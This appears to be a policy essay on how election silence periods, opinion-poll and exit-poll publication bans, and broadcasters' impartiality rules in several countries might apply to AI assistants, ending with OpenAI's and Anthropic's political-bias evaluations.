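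By that reasoning, a legislature that silences one medium has to justify treating it differently from others. To defend a law aimed only at AI assistants, the Hungarian government would need evidence that their influence on voters is more like television's than cinemas'. The Dutch tests, in which chatbots kept putting the same two parties on top, would help its case, although the low share of voters who ask chatbots how to vote would weaken it.

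In 2011, Slovenia's Constitutional Court struck down a seven-day ban on publishing polls. According to Drugda's *50-day Silence Period on Publication of Opinion Polls Before Election in Slovakia* (2019), both the Slovenian and Hungarian judges considered a short period for reflection legitimate, but the Slovenian court also questioned whether any such rule was still meaningful in the digital age. Slovenia kept its election silence, which The Slovenia Times' *Proposal to ban pre-election polls voted down* describes as a ban on campaigning and new polls that covers the day before the vote and lasts until polling stations close.

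For years Slovenia applied its campaign silence to ordinary conversation, prosecuting and fining people who praised or criticized candidates on social media, in online forums or even in restaurants. In 2016 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of someone who had written "Great interview! Worth reading!" on Facebook, and ruled that not every opinion is propaganda. The ruling should also protect an assistant that describes a candidate's interview as informative, though probably not one that then recommends the candidate.

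The Constitutional Court of Bulgaria's *Decision № 1 of 12 May 2009 on Constitutional Case № 5/2009* (2009) concerned that year's changes to the election law on a vote threshold for coalitions, single-seat constituencies and vacant seats. It did not cover campaign silence or opinion polls, so the frequent claim that the court ruled in 2009 that silence and poll bans both violate free speech is doubtful. Bulgaria still has a silence period on the day before the vote and on voting day, and a provider should not treat the supposed ruling as a defense.

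Hungarian authorities fined a satirical party for offering an app through which voters could anonymously share photographs of their referendum ballots. In *Magyar Kétfarkú Kutya Párt v. Hungary* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights found that the fine violated free expression because the principle behind it was too vague for the party to foresee that the app was unlawful. The case did not concern campaign silence, and an AI provider is not a political party, but a company fined under an old silence rule that nobody had ever applied to private replies could make a similar complaint.

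The US and Canadian supreme courts have disagreed about whether campaign silence protects voters from late attacks. In *Mills v. Alabama* (1966), the US Supreme Court overturned the prosecution of a newspaper editor for an election-day editorial. It observed that Alabama's law let people make accusations until the last minute of the day before the election, then made it a crime to answer them. In *Harper v. Canada* (2004), Canada's Supreme Court upheld a one-day advertising blackout, partly because the blackout gave others a chance to respond to misleading advertisements. The Canadian rule is easier to defend on this ground because it stops advertisements but lets journalists and rivals keep talking.

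*Burson v. Freeman* (1992) softened the American position on campaign silence only slightly. The judges upheld Tennessee's ban on campaigning within 100 feet of polling places because of a long history of intimidation and fraud there, not because voters needed quiet. Neither danger arises when a voter uses a chatbot on a phone at home.

### Does a quiet day still work?

The Slovenian judges had good reason for their doubt. In the year of their ruling, OSCE/ODIHR's *Early Elections of the National Assembly, 4 December 2011* described social media as a noticeable means of campaigning in Slovenia. A silence rule can stop a television station, but old posts keep circulating, the rule is hard to enforce against people abroad, and no authority can prosecute everyone who praises a candidate online. Early voting weakens the rule further. Around half of Australia's votes in 2022 came in before polling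 day, many before the broadcast blackout began.

Uneven enforcement is also a danger. If nearly everyone breaks a rule, officials can choose whom to punish, and a government can use campaign silence rules against its opponents, as Russia did in 2021.

The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, nevertheless accepts a short period of reflection. Drugda quotes its joint guidelines with the OSCE, which say the purpose is to let voters "absorb and digest" the information from the campaign without pressure. Both bodies stress that the period should be short. When Ukraine followed their advice and cut its blackout on polls from 15 days to one, they said the restriction was now in line with accepted principles.

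This defense does not depend on complete quiet. If parties stop holding rallies and buying advertisements, voters get a somewhat calmer day even if their friends keep arguing online. The Council of Europe recommended in 2007 that states consider either banning partisan messages on the day before the vote or providing for their correction. Correction seems the better response to a false accusation, because silence may just leave it unchallenged.

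Two late attacks show the difficulty. In May 2017, hacked files from Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign appeared online a few hours before the French silence began. His team issued a statement just before midnight and then had to stop commenting. The electoral commission asked the media not to report on the contents, most French outlets held back, and Macron won easily. In Slovakia in 2023, a fabricated recording in which opposition leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss how to rig the election spread during the country's two-day silence. The silence made it harder for him and the media to rebut the recording. Brazil's 72-hour rule on synthetic media targets this kind of attack. Silence probably helped Macron and hurt Šimečka, but nobody has shown that it changed either result.

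An authority could enforce campaign silence far more completely on AI assistants than on millions of social media users, because a handful of companies run the most popular assistants. But it has less reason to do so when voters ask for help thinking through their own choice. The case for silence is stronger when an assistant volunteers a recommendation or writes campaign posts in bulk, since both add to the pressure that a reflection day is meant to relieve.

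#### Measured effects

No study appears to have isolated the effect of a silence period on how people vote. Doing so would be hard because silence normally starts across a whole country at once, leaving no comparison group. Hungary abolished its silence period but also changed its electoral system before the same election, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. India's phased voting offers a better opportunity because silence applies in some areas while others are still campaigning, although national news reaches both.

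Research on advertising gives indirect support for a short pause. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel, Green and Shaw, 2011) describes an experiment that randomly varied when and how heavily about $2 million of advertising for the governor of Texas ran in different media markets. Daily interviews with around 1,000 voters showed that the television advertisements shifted preferences strongly, but most of the effect faded within about a week. A day or two without advertisements might therefore remove part of a last-minute push. However, the experiment took place months before the election, when voters had more time to forget.

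Persuasion by chatbot may outlast a campaign silence period. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for positions on British political issues, and more than a third of their immediate effect on opinions remained after a month. The study measured opinions on issues rather than votes, and its chatbots were instructed to persuade, unlike an ordinary assistant. If the effects of ordinary political conversations last similarly long, silencing an assistant during the silence period would do little to reduce the influence of what it had already told voters.

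## Handling bans on publishing polls and early results

Whether an answer breaches a silence rule usually depends on whether it urges anyone to vote a certain way. A polling ban covers the figure itself, so reporting it neutrally still breaches the ban. Commentators often confuse four kinds of rule: bans on opinion polls before the vote, bans on exit polls while voting continues, bans on releasing counted results before all polling stations close, and duties to register a poll or state its method.

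Providers have to handle bans on polls separately from bans on early results, as one evening in Andalusia shows. On 17 May 2026, the polling stations at a school in Seville opened late, so voting there ran until 8:43 p.m. instead of 8 p.m. The region's electoral authority, the Junta Electoral de Andalucía (2026), withheld all figures from the count until 8:43 but let the media publish poll results from 8 p.m., citing the constitution's protection of free expression and the principle of proportionality. For those 43 minutes, an assistant could lawfully report a poll of the election but not the first counted votes. The board's president signed the decision just after 2 p.m. that day, so providers had less than six hours to notice it before 8 p.m.

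### The rules by country

| Country | What nobody may publish | Example | Older polls | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Any poll, in the last 15 days | 9 to 25 May 2026, municipal elections | Covered | Order to display a notice of the breach |
| Spain | Any poll, in the last five days | 12 to 17 May 2026, Andalusia | Covered, on the usual reading | €3,000 to €30,000; in criminal cases three months to a year in prison, a fine and a ban from one's occupation |
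| France | New polls, on the eve and day of the vote | 14–15 and 21–22 March 2026, municipal elections | Allowed with date, outlet and pollster | €75,000, or €375,000 for a company |
| South Korea | Polls taken during the six-day blackout | 28 May to 3 June 2026, local elections | Allowed with the date of the poll | Prison or a fine |
| India | Exit polls, until voting ends everywhere | 19 April to 1 June 2024, general election | A separate 48-hour rule covers opinion polls | Up to two years in prison, a fine, or both |
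| United Kingdom | Exit polls and forecasts based on them, until voting ends | 7 May 2026, until 10 p.m. | Not covered | A fine or up to six months in prison |
| Brazil | Polls that the pollster has not registered | Since 1 January 2026 | Allowed if registered | R$53,205 to R$106,410 |

The Spanish entries are based on the election law in the official gazette, BOE (1985). The French ban days follow from the voting dates in Arcom's *Rapport sur la campagne des élections municipales 2026* (2026), and the Korean ban days follow from Asia Economy's *Local Elections Enter 'Blackout Period'... Spotlight on Battleground Regions*.

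Bans on early results have their own scope and penalties. In France, publishing partial results before the last mainland polling station closes carries a fine of up to €3,750, a twentieth of the maximum for illegally publishing a poll. Elections to the European Parliament take place over four days, and no member state may officially release its results until the last country has finished voting. That rule applies to governments, so a Dutch exit poll can be published on Thursday, before Italians vote on Sunday.

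Duties to register or describe a poll last much longer than the bans. Brazil has no blackout on opinion polls, because its Supreme Court struck down a 15-day ban in 2006, but since 1 January pollsters have had to register every election poll at least five days before releasing it, according to the national electoral court's calendar (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, 2026). In Spain, from the day an election is called, every publication of a poll must include who carried it out, who paid for it, the sample size, the margin of error, the fieldwork dates and the full text of the questions. A bill in the Congreso de los Diputados would also require each respondent's anonymized answers. French law requires such details only when a poll is first published.

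If an assistant's reply counts as publication, a one-line summary of a Spanish poll three weeks before the vote could break the disclosure rule even though no ban applies then. Italy has a similar duty, which the European Audiovisual Observatory describes as also covering internet communications. Giving the pollster, date and sample size with a link to the full details would meet most of the requirements and help the user judge the poll.

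South Korea can forbid the publication of particular polls outside the blackout. In May 2025, nearly three weeks before the blackout for that year's presidential election, the election commission told the People Power Party not to publish a poll on merging two candidacies, according to Asia Economy's *National Election Commission*. A provider relying only on a calendar of ban dates would have missed this restriction.

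### Why web search matters more here

An assistant with web search finds the newest figures and repeats them, which a polling ban forbids regardless of intent. Spain's law covers the "reproduction" of polls as well as their publication. Taiwan's ban before its November 2022 local elections also covered commenting on polls and citing them "through any platform", Focus Taiwan reported. A model without search can only repeat polls published before its training ended.

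The provider can still argue that a reply to one user is not publication. It may also be able to argue that it is not the kind of company the law targets. Italy's ban applies to anyone who makes poll results public, but the law's specific remedy is an order to "the broadcaster or publisher", and an assistant's provider may be neither. These arguments are reasonable, but the provider's defense is weaker than in a campaign silence case, where it can also argue that a neutral answer is not campaigning.

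### Five requests during a ban

The obvious technical response, a date filter that drops search results published after the ban began, works for only some requests.

When a user asks "What do the latest polls say?", an answer with figures disseminates poll results. In Italy, that answer falls within the wording of the ban even if every poll in it was lawfully published a month earlier. In South Korea, the assistant may give the last poll taken before the blackout, with its date. The same filter therefore produces an answer that is lawful in South Korea but probably breaches the ban in Italy.

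Page dates are also unreliable. Asia Economy's *Kim Jeongseop Gongju Mayoral Candidate's Team Files Complaint Against Polling Company* (2026) reports a campaign's complaint that an online article stamped 10 May 2026 described a poll taken on 21 May. Both dates fell before that year's blackout, but a similar error a week later would have let a forbidden poll past a filter that relies on page dates. Tables of polls that editors update every day have the same problem, because the page may be years old. A better filter would read the fieldwork dates in the text.

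An Italian case shows that a ban on publishing polls can cover fact-checks and links to polls from before the ban. On 9 May 2026, the first day of the ban before Reggio Calabria's municipal election, the online newspaper City Now exposed a fake poll circulating in chat groups. It reproduced the fake figures, marked as false, and linked to a genuine poll from 19 April. Within four days it had removed the figures and the link. In *Delibera n. 192/26/CONS* (2026), AGCOM, the Italian communications regulator, still ordered the publisher to display a notice of the breach on its home page for five days. AGCOM did not accept fact-checking as a defense, because the article had still made voting-intention figures known and compared them with an earlier poll.

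An assistant asked "is this poll real?" during the Italian ban could make the same mistake. It can say that the polling company does not exist, but it should leave out the percentages and probably the link to the genuine poll. A date filter would not prevent this mistake, since the genuine poll was already three weeks old.

French law is more permissive, although the authorities have read it narrowly. The statute, Commission des sondages' *Loi n° 77-808 du 19 juillet 1977* (1977), allows polls published before the eve of the vote to stay in circulation, and allows comment on them that names the date, the outlet and the pollster. But Commission des sondages' *Communication rappelant l'interdiction de publication et de diffusion de sondages* (2022), a joint position issued before the 2022 presidential election, states that the ban covers any new dissemination of an old poll and that only existing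 pages may remain online. A reply about an old poll written on Saturday could therefore count as either permitted comment or forbidden dissemination. Linking to the old page without repeating its figures is the safest course in France.

Blocking every mention of polls would go too far, since a student may want to know how wrong the polls were at an election ten years ago. It is harder to decide whether to block polls about a different upcoming election. Before Spain's general election of April 2019, the central electoral board reasoned in an instruction (BOE, 2019) that polls on the local, regional and European elections a month later could also influence the general election. A filter for that week would have had to cover polls on all four elections.

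*A poll published abroad.* Spanish law bans publishing polls but not conducting them, and ElNacional.cat notes that parties keep polling for their own use in the last days before an election. According to La Marea, El Periòdic d'Andorra, an Andorran newspaper that belonged to a Spanish media group, published polls on Spanish elections during the bans of 2008, 2010 and 2015. Spanish voters could read them online.

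A voter who reads the Andorran site breaks no rule, but an assistant that repeats its figures to someone in Madrid is disseminating them in Spain. A date filter handles this request rather well because the Andorran page carries a date within the ban. A block list of Spanish news sites would miss it. French law raises the same problem because it covers polls made public on French territory. *Proposition de loi visant à renforcer l'encadrement de l'usage* (Léaument, Panot and colleagues, 2026), a bill proposed in April 2026, would state expressly that the law covers news outlets reporting on polls published abroad. Even if the bill passes, a court would have to decide whether a chatbot is a news outlet.

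*A prediction-market price.* On a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay out if a candidate wins, so a price of 60 cents on the dollar implies a chance of roughly 60%. Under the French definition this isn't a poll, because a poll requires someone to question a sample of people. The wording in other countries is wider. AGCOM's rules for the 2026 municipal elections extended the ban to expressions of opinion that could influence voters through the way they are produced and spread. In Peru, Jurado Nacional de Elecciones' *Resolucion 0834 2025 JNE* (2026) refers to polls and "projections of any nature" about election results, which probably includes a market price. (Some places also restrict betting on elections, but that is a separate question from whether an assistant may quote the odds.)

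A betting market's price can also reveal some of the information that the ban is meant to withhold, because private polling continues during a ban and anyone who has seen the results can trade on them. In 2024 a French trader who bet tens of millions of dollars on Donald Trump had commissioned his own polls. A market is still a poor substitute for a poll, because it gives a candidate's chance of winning rather than their share of the vote, and one rich trader can move the price in a small market. Filtering pages by date would do little, because a page that is months old may show a live price. The provider would have to exclude market sites for the length of the ban.

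*The model's own forecast.* French law treats vote simulations based on polls as polls, so a forecast the model derives from published polls may count, while a guess from general knowledge should not. Britain's exit-poll rule covers any forecast that is, or "might reasonably be taken to be", based on what people said after voting. The rule could therefore cover an assistant's statement to a user at 6 p.m. on election day that early indications favor Labour, even if the model invented those indications.

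If a user asks the model to play a thousand French voters and report how they would vote, the result is not a poll, because nobody has questioned real people. But using the word *sondage* for an election survey that does not meet the legal definition is a separate offence, with the same €75,000 fine. A date filter does not stop forecasts or simulations, because the model can produce both without fetching a page. The provider has to handle them through the standing instructions or a check on the drafted answer.

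Exit polls add a timing problem to all five requests. Jeong (2026) reported in *How accurate will they be this time* that South Korea's three main broadcasters had scheduled their joint exit poll for 6 p.m. on 3 June 2026. A filter that works by whole days would either release the figures too early or withhold them all evening, when most people want them.

### How bans have been evaded or abandoned

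Publication abroad also weakened the French ban, which once covered the week before a vote. An Assemblée nationale report quotes a complaint that companies, newspapers and lobbies could commission confidential polls, and everyone else could find the forbidden figures on the internet, on foreign television and in foreign newspapers. In 2001 France's highest criminal court held that the week-long ban violated free expression, and in 2002 Parliament reduced it to the eve and day of the vote.

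People also got around the shorter ban. During the 2012 presidential election, Belgian and Swiss media published early estimates, and French Twitter users shared them in code under #RadioLondres, using nicknames for the candidates. A filter for the word "poll" would have missed these tweets. President Nicolas Sarkozy called the rules outdated, but the head of the polling commission defended them in International Business Times' *French pollsters agree to forego early exit polls*. She said that all voters had a right to the same information and that early projections might influence people who had not yet voted.

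The Commission des sondages had more success with the few companies able to produce the figures. In 2022 the eight main French pollsters promised not to conduct exit polls on the day of the first round. The commission could then announce that any exit poll in circulation was a rumor or a manipulation, and that no reliable estimate from counted votes could exist before 7:45 p.m. If a similar promise is in force and a user asks about a leaked exit poll at 5 p.m., an assistant can explain why the poll is almost certainly false without repeating its figures, which is more helpful than refusing.

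Italy has kept its long ban, although AGCOM formally warned the government in 2023 that the law containing it needed revision (Di Giorgi, 2023, *AGCOM sends a warning to the government*).

#### The Canadian cases

Canada's Supreme Court has ruled in opposite ways on bans on publishing opinion polls and early results. In *Thomson Newspapers v. Canada* (1998), it struck down, by five votes to three, a ban on publishing new polls in the last three days of a campaign. The government defended the ban mainly by pointing to the danger of a faulty late poll. The majority found that it had little evidence of such harm and that the ban withheld accurate polls along with inaccurate ones. The majority also said that requiring pollsters to disclose their methods would have restricted speech less. Parliament then adopted a disclosure duty and limited the blackout on new polls to polling day.

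*R. v. Bryan* (2007) upheld section 329 of the election law, Canada's former ban on publishing early results. Paul Bryan of British Columbia had deliberately posted results from Atlantic Canada on his website during the 2000 election, and a court fined him C$1,000. The judges split five to four, and Justice Bastarache, who had written the majority opinion in *Thomson*, wrote the leading opinion. The cases differed on equality among voters, because everyone can see a published poll but only those who vote late can use early results. The delay also lasted only a few hours.

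By then the ban protected very little. Canada had staggered its voting hours since 1996, so late voters could learn the results from fewer than a tenth of the districts before they voted. Twitter users broke the ban in large numbers in 2011, three years before its repeal. The court's argument about equality may still have been right, but Parliament had already achieved most of that equality by changing the voting hours, without restricting anyone's speech.

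### Do published polls change votes?

The best evidence of a large effect concerns exit polls. *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (2015), by Morton, Muller, Page and Torgler, examines a change in French voting times. Some western overseas territories used to vote after exit-poll estimates from mainland France had already revealed the winner. A reform moved their vote a day earlier, while other overseas territories kept their timetable and served as a comparison. The paper estimates that knowing the outcome lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points, and finds that those who still voted were more likely to choose the expected winner. The territories are small and far from Paris, and moving the vote to Saturday may have had its own effects, so the figure could be different elsewhere.

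Ordinary polls seem to have much less influence on turnout. *One in a Million* (Gerber, Hoffman, Morgan and Raymond, 2020) reports two field experiments run during US elections for governor in 2010 and 2014. The researchers showed some voters a poll suggesting a close race and others a poll suggesting a comfortable lead. In 2010, the polls changed voters' beliefs about how close the race was, but not whether they voted. The larger 2014 experiment also found little effect on turnout.

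Rankings can affect whom people choose. Granzier, Pons and Tricaud (2023), in *Coordination and Bandwagon Effects*, compared French candidates who finished just ahead of a rival in the first round with those who finished just behind. Despite almost equal support, the higher-ranked candidates won the second round more often, partly because voters and parties used the ranking to unite behind one candidate. The study examined election results rather than polls, but a published poll supplies a similar ranking. The finding also gives an argument against long bans, since tactical voters need to know who has a chance.

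This evidence supports bans on exit polls and early results much more strongly than it supports Italy's fifteen-day ban on publishing opinion polls. Withholding an exit poll for a few hours does voters little harm and may prevent a loss of turnout, so a provider has good reason to do it even where the law does not clearly cover assistants. A long ban on ordinary polls keeps useful information from voters to prevent an effect that researchers have struggled to find.

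Lawmakers may also pay too little attention to forecasts. In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Westwood, Messing and Lelkes found that people who saw a candidate's chance of winning became more certain of the outcome than people who saw the expected vote share. Showing the chance of winning also reduced participation in an experimental voting game. A candidate with 55% support in the polls may have a 90% chance of winning, and readers easily confuse the two numbers. An assistant that withholds a poll but gives its own odds, or a prediction market's, could therefore discourage more voters than one that reports the poll.

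## Using broadcasters' impartiality duties as a standard for answers

An assistant that discusses several parties has to decide how much of its answer to give each one. Polling bans only determine which figures it should leave out, but broadcasters have worked under rules on this problem for decades. Brazil's electoral court directly forbids AI systems to favor a candidate, but in Britain, France, Germany and the United States the broadcasting rules don't bind assistants. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise political neutrality, however, so they have to decide what it means. The four countries' broadcasting rules differ in how they define fairness, especially in how much attention a small party should get.

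### Due weight in Britain

Ofcom's *Section five*, part of the British broadcasting code, defines impartiality as "not favouring one side over another". Broadcasters need only be *duly* impartial, which means impartial to a degree that is adequate or appropriate for the subject and the type of program. They don't have to give every view equal time or represent every argument. Rule 5.4 bars the company that provides the service from expressing its own opinions on political controversies. Presenters outside the news may express theirs, as long as alternative viewpoints are adequately represented.

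Ofcom's *Section six* (2024) adds stricter rules for elections. Rule 6.2 requires broadcasters to give "due weight" to parties and independent candidates, and to consider "evidence of past electoral support and/or current support". In its *Election Digest 2024* (2024), Ofcom puts more weight on past results than on opinion polls.

The code sets different rules for naming candidates and for inviting them to take part. A report on a single constituency must list every candidate standing there. If one of them takes part, the broadcaster must also invite rivals whose parties have significant past or current support, and independents with similar support, but it need not invite the others.

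Ofcom acts after the broadcast, usually on a complaint. According to Ofcom's *Holding broadcasters to account*, a dedicated team handles election complaints faster during campaigns, and a committee of Ofcom's board can be brought in. Before the 2024 general election, Ofcom warned that it was likely to treat any breach of the election rules as serious and to consider statutory sanctions, as Advanced Television reported in *UK broadcasters warned on due impartiality*.

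### Counted minutes in France, graded parties in Germany

French law measures broadcasters' fairness by the time they give each candidate. Radio and television stations record how long each candidate and their supporters speak, and report the totals to Arcom, the broadcasting regulator. For a presidential election, they also count airtime, which includes coverage about a candidate unless it is plainly unfavorable.

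The standard changes as the vote approaches. Once the list of presidential candidates is published, the law requires "equity", meaning time in proportion to a candidate's standing. Stations judge that standing by recent election results, opinion polls and how actively the candidate is campaigning. When the official campaign opens, about two weeks before the first round, candidates must get equal time. Nathalie Arthaud, who won 0.6% of the vote in 2022, was therefore due as much time in those two weeks as President Emmanuel Macron. Stations also have to offer comparable time slots, so they can't make up one candidate's shortfall overnight, when few people are watching or listening. For municipal and parliamentary elections, news coverage only has to meet the equity standard.

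Arcom can warn a station, issue a formal notice and, if the breach is repeated, impose a fine. A station can also comply with strict equality by covering everyone less, which is the rule's weakness. French broadcasters complained of this when the period of strict equality lasted about five weeks, and Parliament shortened it in 2016.

Under Section 5 of Germany's Political Parties Act, a public body providing facilities or services should treat all parties equally, but may vary the amount according to each party's importance, down to the minimum the party needs. Importance depends particularly on previous election results. A party with a full parliamentary group must get at least half as much as any other party. These rules govern the free slots for parties' own election broadcasts. Public broadcasters have more editorial freedom in debates and interviews, but they must have a coherent plan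 for whom to invite and follow it.

German parties enforce broadcasters' impartiality duties themselves by going to court, often days before a program. BSW, a party founded in January 2024, had no past election results when the public broadcaster WDR left it out of a televised debate before that June's European election. An appeal court ordered WDR to admit BSW, which was polling as well as or better than some of the invited parties. In February 2025 BSW sued again over a federal election program, but the same court ruled against it, accepting a plan to invite only the candidates of the four strongest parties. BSW then won 4.98% of the vote, just short of the 5% it needed to enter parliament, though nobody can say whether appearing on the program would have changed that.

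### Equal time in the United States

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted the fairness doctrine in 1949, requiring broadcasters to cover controversial public issues and air contrasting views. The Supreme Court upheld the doctrine in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), relying on the scarcity of frequencies. The FCC stopped enforcing it in 1987, and no general impartiality duty replaced it.

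The equal-time rule in section 315 of the Communications Act still requires a station that lets one legally qualified candidate use its facilities to give an equal opportunity to every other candidate for that office who asks, regardless of their support. According to a notice from the Federal Communications Commission's Media Bureau, FCC (2026), this means comparable time and placement rather than identical minutes. Since 1959 the law has exempted genuine newscasts, news interviews, documentaries and live coverage of news events.

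The main dispute is now over the exemption for interviews. In 2006 the Media Bureau applied it to interviews on "The Tonight Show with Jay Leno", and many stations assumed that other talk shows qualified too. The January 2026 notice rejected that assumption and said the FCC had seen no evidence that any current late-night or daytime talk show would qualify. Covington's *FCC Issues Guidance Focused on Candidate Appearances on Talk Shows* (2026) points out that such a notice cannot overturn earlier rulings. Shortly afterwards the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, confirmed an investigation of ABC's daytime show "The View", which he had accused of giving Democrats a platform without offering Republicans equal time (Terry and Ugland, *Unequal Enforcement Of The Equal Time Rule*, 2026). The notice is addressed to television stations, although the statute also covers talk radio.

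ABC asked the FCC to declare *The View* exempt, and the Media Bureau opened the petition to public comment in May (*FCC Seeks Comment on Whether ABC's The View Qualifies*, 2026). ABC relies on a 2002 FCC decision that exempted the program (Noveck, 2026, *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over 'The View'*). The show has booked fewer candidates since February (Tani, 2026, *'The View' throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry*). As in France, a broadcaster worried about unequal coverage could choose to offer less coverage.

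In a separate case, Carr ordered early license reviews of ABC's eight local stations in spring 2026, although the reviews were not due until October 2028. A federal judge blocked them in November (Folkenflik, 2026, *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump*). The judge called it "not a close case" and accused the FCC of retaliating against ABC for protected speech (Butts, 2026, *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss*). The FCC plans to appeal. The ruling concerned licenses and did not affect the equal-time rule, but it shows that such powers can be misused, which is a good reason to be careful about letting a government official decide whether a particular assistant is neutral.

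### Four rules for an assistant

| System | What has to be fair | Equivalent rule for an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Coverage, in proportion to support and relevance | Give each party the weight its support and the question justify, name every candidate in a local race, and never express the provider's own view |
| France | Total time per candidate | Count the words about each candidate across all users, aiming for proportion first and equality in the last two weeks |
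| Germany | Each party's share compared with the largest share | Vary length with a party's importance, but give no established party less than half the longest entry |
| United States | Access for rival candidates | Give any candidate's side the same help that a rival's side would get on request |

The French rule would work worst. If users ask about one candidate three times as often as another, the totals will be unequal even if every answer is fair. The provider could equalize them only by having the assistant bring up the less discussed candidate in unrelated conversations or shorten its answers about the other.

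The American rule is the easiest to adapt. The original applies only when candidates themselves appear, so an ordinary answer about a candidate would never trigger it. Under an adapted version, a user who wants the best case for one side should get as much help as a user who wants the best case for the other. Providers can test this directly, as Anthropic does.

### Six hundred words on five parties

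Suppose a British voter asks an assistant what the main parties offer, and it has 600 words to divide among five of them. The table below takes past votes from the 2024 general election and current support from the national projection of the May 2026 local elections, as reproduced in Electoral Reform Society's *How would each party have done* (2026). The projection is an estimate from real votes rather than a poll, but it is recent and covers all five parties. The last column divides the words in proportion to past votes, then applies the German minimum of half the largest share to every party.

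| Party | 2024 vote | May 2026 projection | Words if equal | Words by past votes | Words by current support | Words by past votes, with German minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 33.7% | 17% | 120 | 223 | 109 | 187 |
| Conservatives | 23.7% | 17% | 120 | 157 | 109 | 132 |
| Reform UK | 14.3% | 26% | 120 | 95 | 166 | 94 |
| Liberal Democrats | 12.2% | 16% | 120 | 81 | 102 | 94 |
| Greens | 6.7% | 18% | 120 | 44 | 115 | 94 |

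(Rounding makes the last two columns add up to 601.)

Labour and the Conservatives do best when words are divided by past votes, Reform UK when they are divided by current support, and the Liberal Democrats and Greens when they are divided equally. No division is neutral, since each party could cite a respectable principle that favors it. The choice matters most for the Greens, who get 115 words by current support but 44 by past votes, which is about two sentences and hardly enough to explain a housing policy. Ofcom's preference for past results would put them nearer 44 if the general election were the only past result that counted.

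Dividing an answer's words among the parties by their poll shares would produce slightly larger differences than using the projection. The projection puts the first and fifth parties ten points apart, while the Electoral Reform Society's *What did the UK polls say in April 2026?* (2026) found a gap of 14.2 points, the narrowest on record.

Suppose that a sixth party, founded after the 2024 election, holds the entire 6% that the projection gives to "others". It gets 100 words if the answer is divided equally, 36 if it is divided by current support and none if it is divided by past votes. The German minimum would not help, because it protects only parties with a parliamentary group. Dividing by past votes therefore excludes a new party until it has fought an election, which is roughly what WDR tried to do to BSW in 2024. Equal division can give very small parties too much space. If twenty parties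 are standing, each gets 30 words, so a party with a few hundred members gets as much space as a governing party.

The strongest argument for giving parties unequal coverage was that airtime is limited. A half-hour evening news program can give one party more time only by giving others less. An assistant's user can ask for more, so there is little reason to give the Greens 44 words and Labour 223. It would be better to use support figures to decide which parties to include when the user hasn't said, and then describe those parties at similar length. For a single constituency, the assistant can list everyone standing, as Ofcom requires of broadcasters, and offer details on any of them. Support should affect the content when the user wants to know about it, for instance when they ask who is likely to win.

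Equal length is also a fairly crude measure of impartiality. Answers can give every party 120 words and still always open with the same party, or describe one party's plans and another's scandals.

### What does not carry over from broadcasting

Rule 5.5 of the British broadcasting code lets a broadcaster achieve due impartiality within one program or over a series of programs taken as a whole. A one-sided interview on Monday can be acceptable if the other side gets its turn on Tuesday. For major controversies, including election coverage, the code is stricter and requires a wide range of significant views in each program or in clearly linked and timely programs. Even this stricter requirement relies on an audience that could see the coverage of both sides.

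A broadcaster can sometimes offset a slanted program with others in its schedule, but an assistant's users don't see each other's conversations. If the model leans toward Labour in one conversation and toward Reform UK in another, its answers may be balanced on average, but each user got a slanted one. The average still matters, because a consistent lean would affect many voters in the same direction. A provider therefore has to check both individual answers and the average.

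Users also choose the topics an assistant covers, a decision that editors make in broadcasting. If a user asks five questions about Labour's tax plans and none about another party's, the imbalance reflects only the user's interest, and adding a paragraph on the Liberal Democrats to each answer would be odd and irritating. The assistant can still answer hostile and friendly questions with the same facts. Someone who asks why Labour's plan will ruin the country and someone who asks why it will save it should both learn what the plan contains and what economists dispute about it.

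Enforcement is also harder, because neither regulators nor rival parties can see private conversations. A regulator could ask its own test questions, but only the provider can measure what users receive. Outside audits supply some of the missing information, but for the rest the public depends on what providers choose to measure and publish.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic test for political bias

Neither company weighs parties by their support. Both describe fairness as a way of treating the user and the argument.

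OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) states that ChatGPT should have no political bias "in any direction". The company wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each topic: liberal and emotionally charged, liberal but calm, neutral, conservative but calm, and conservative and charged. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, then graded ChatGPT's answers for five faults:

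- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's slant;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side when several deserve it;
- refusing to engage without good reason.

Bias scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI found about 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias. Charged questions produced moderate bias, and liberal ones biased the answers more than conservative ones did.

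OpenAI also graded a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That would still allow up to 100,000 such responses in every billion. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the share among political answers would be far more useful to an electoral authority. The test also left out web search, although many answers during a campaign depend on fetched pages.

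Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets out similar aims. Claude should not volunteer political opinions, should prefer neutral terms, and should be able to describe each side's views in a way that side would recognize. Anthropic pursues these aims through training and standing instructions to Claude. The standard covers Anthropic's own platforms, but businesses that build on Claude may configure it to reflect their own values.

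Anthropic's test uses pairs of requests, such as one for an argument in favour of the Democrats' approach to health care and another for an argument in favour of the Republicans'. There are 1,350 pairs, made from 150 topics and nine types of task, from persuasive essays to funny stories. According to the technical description, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, a grading model compares the two answers and judges whether the first is better, the second is better, or they are similarly helpful. A pair passes if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability above one half. The headline score is the percentage of pairs that pass.

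| Model | Pairs treated even-handedly |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

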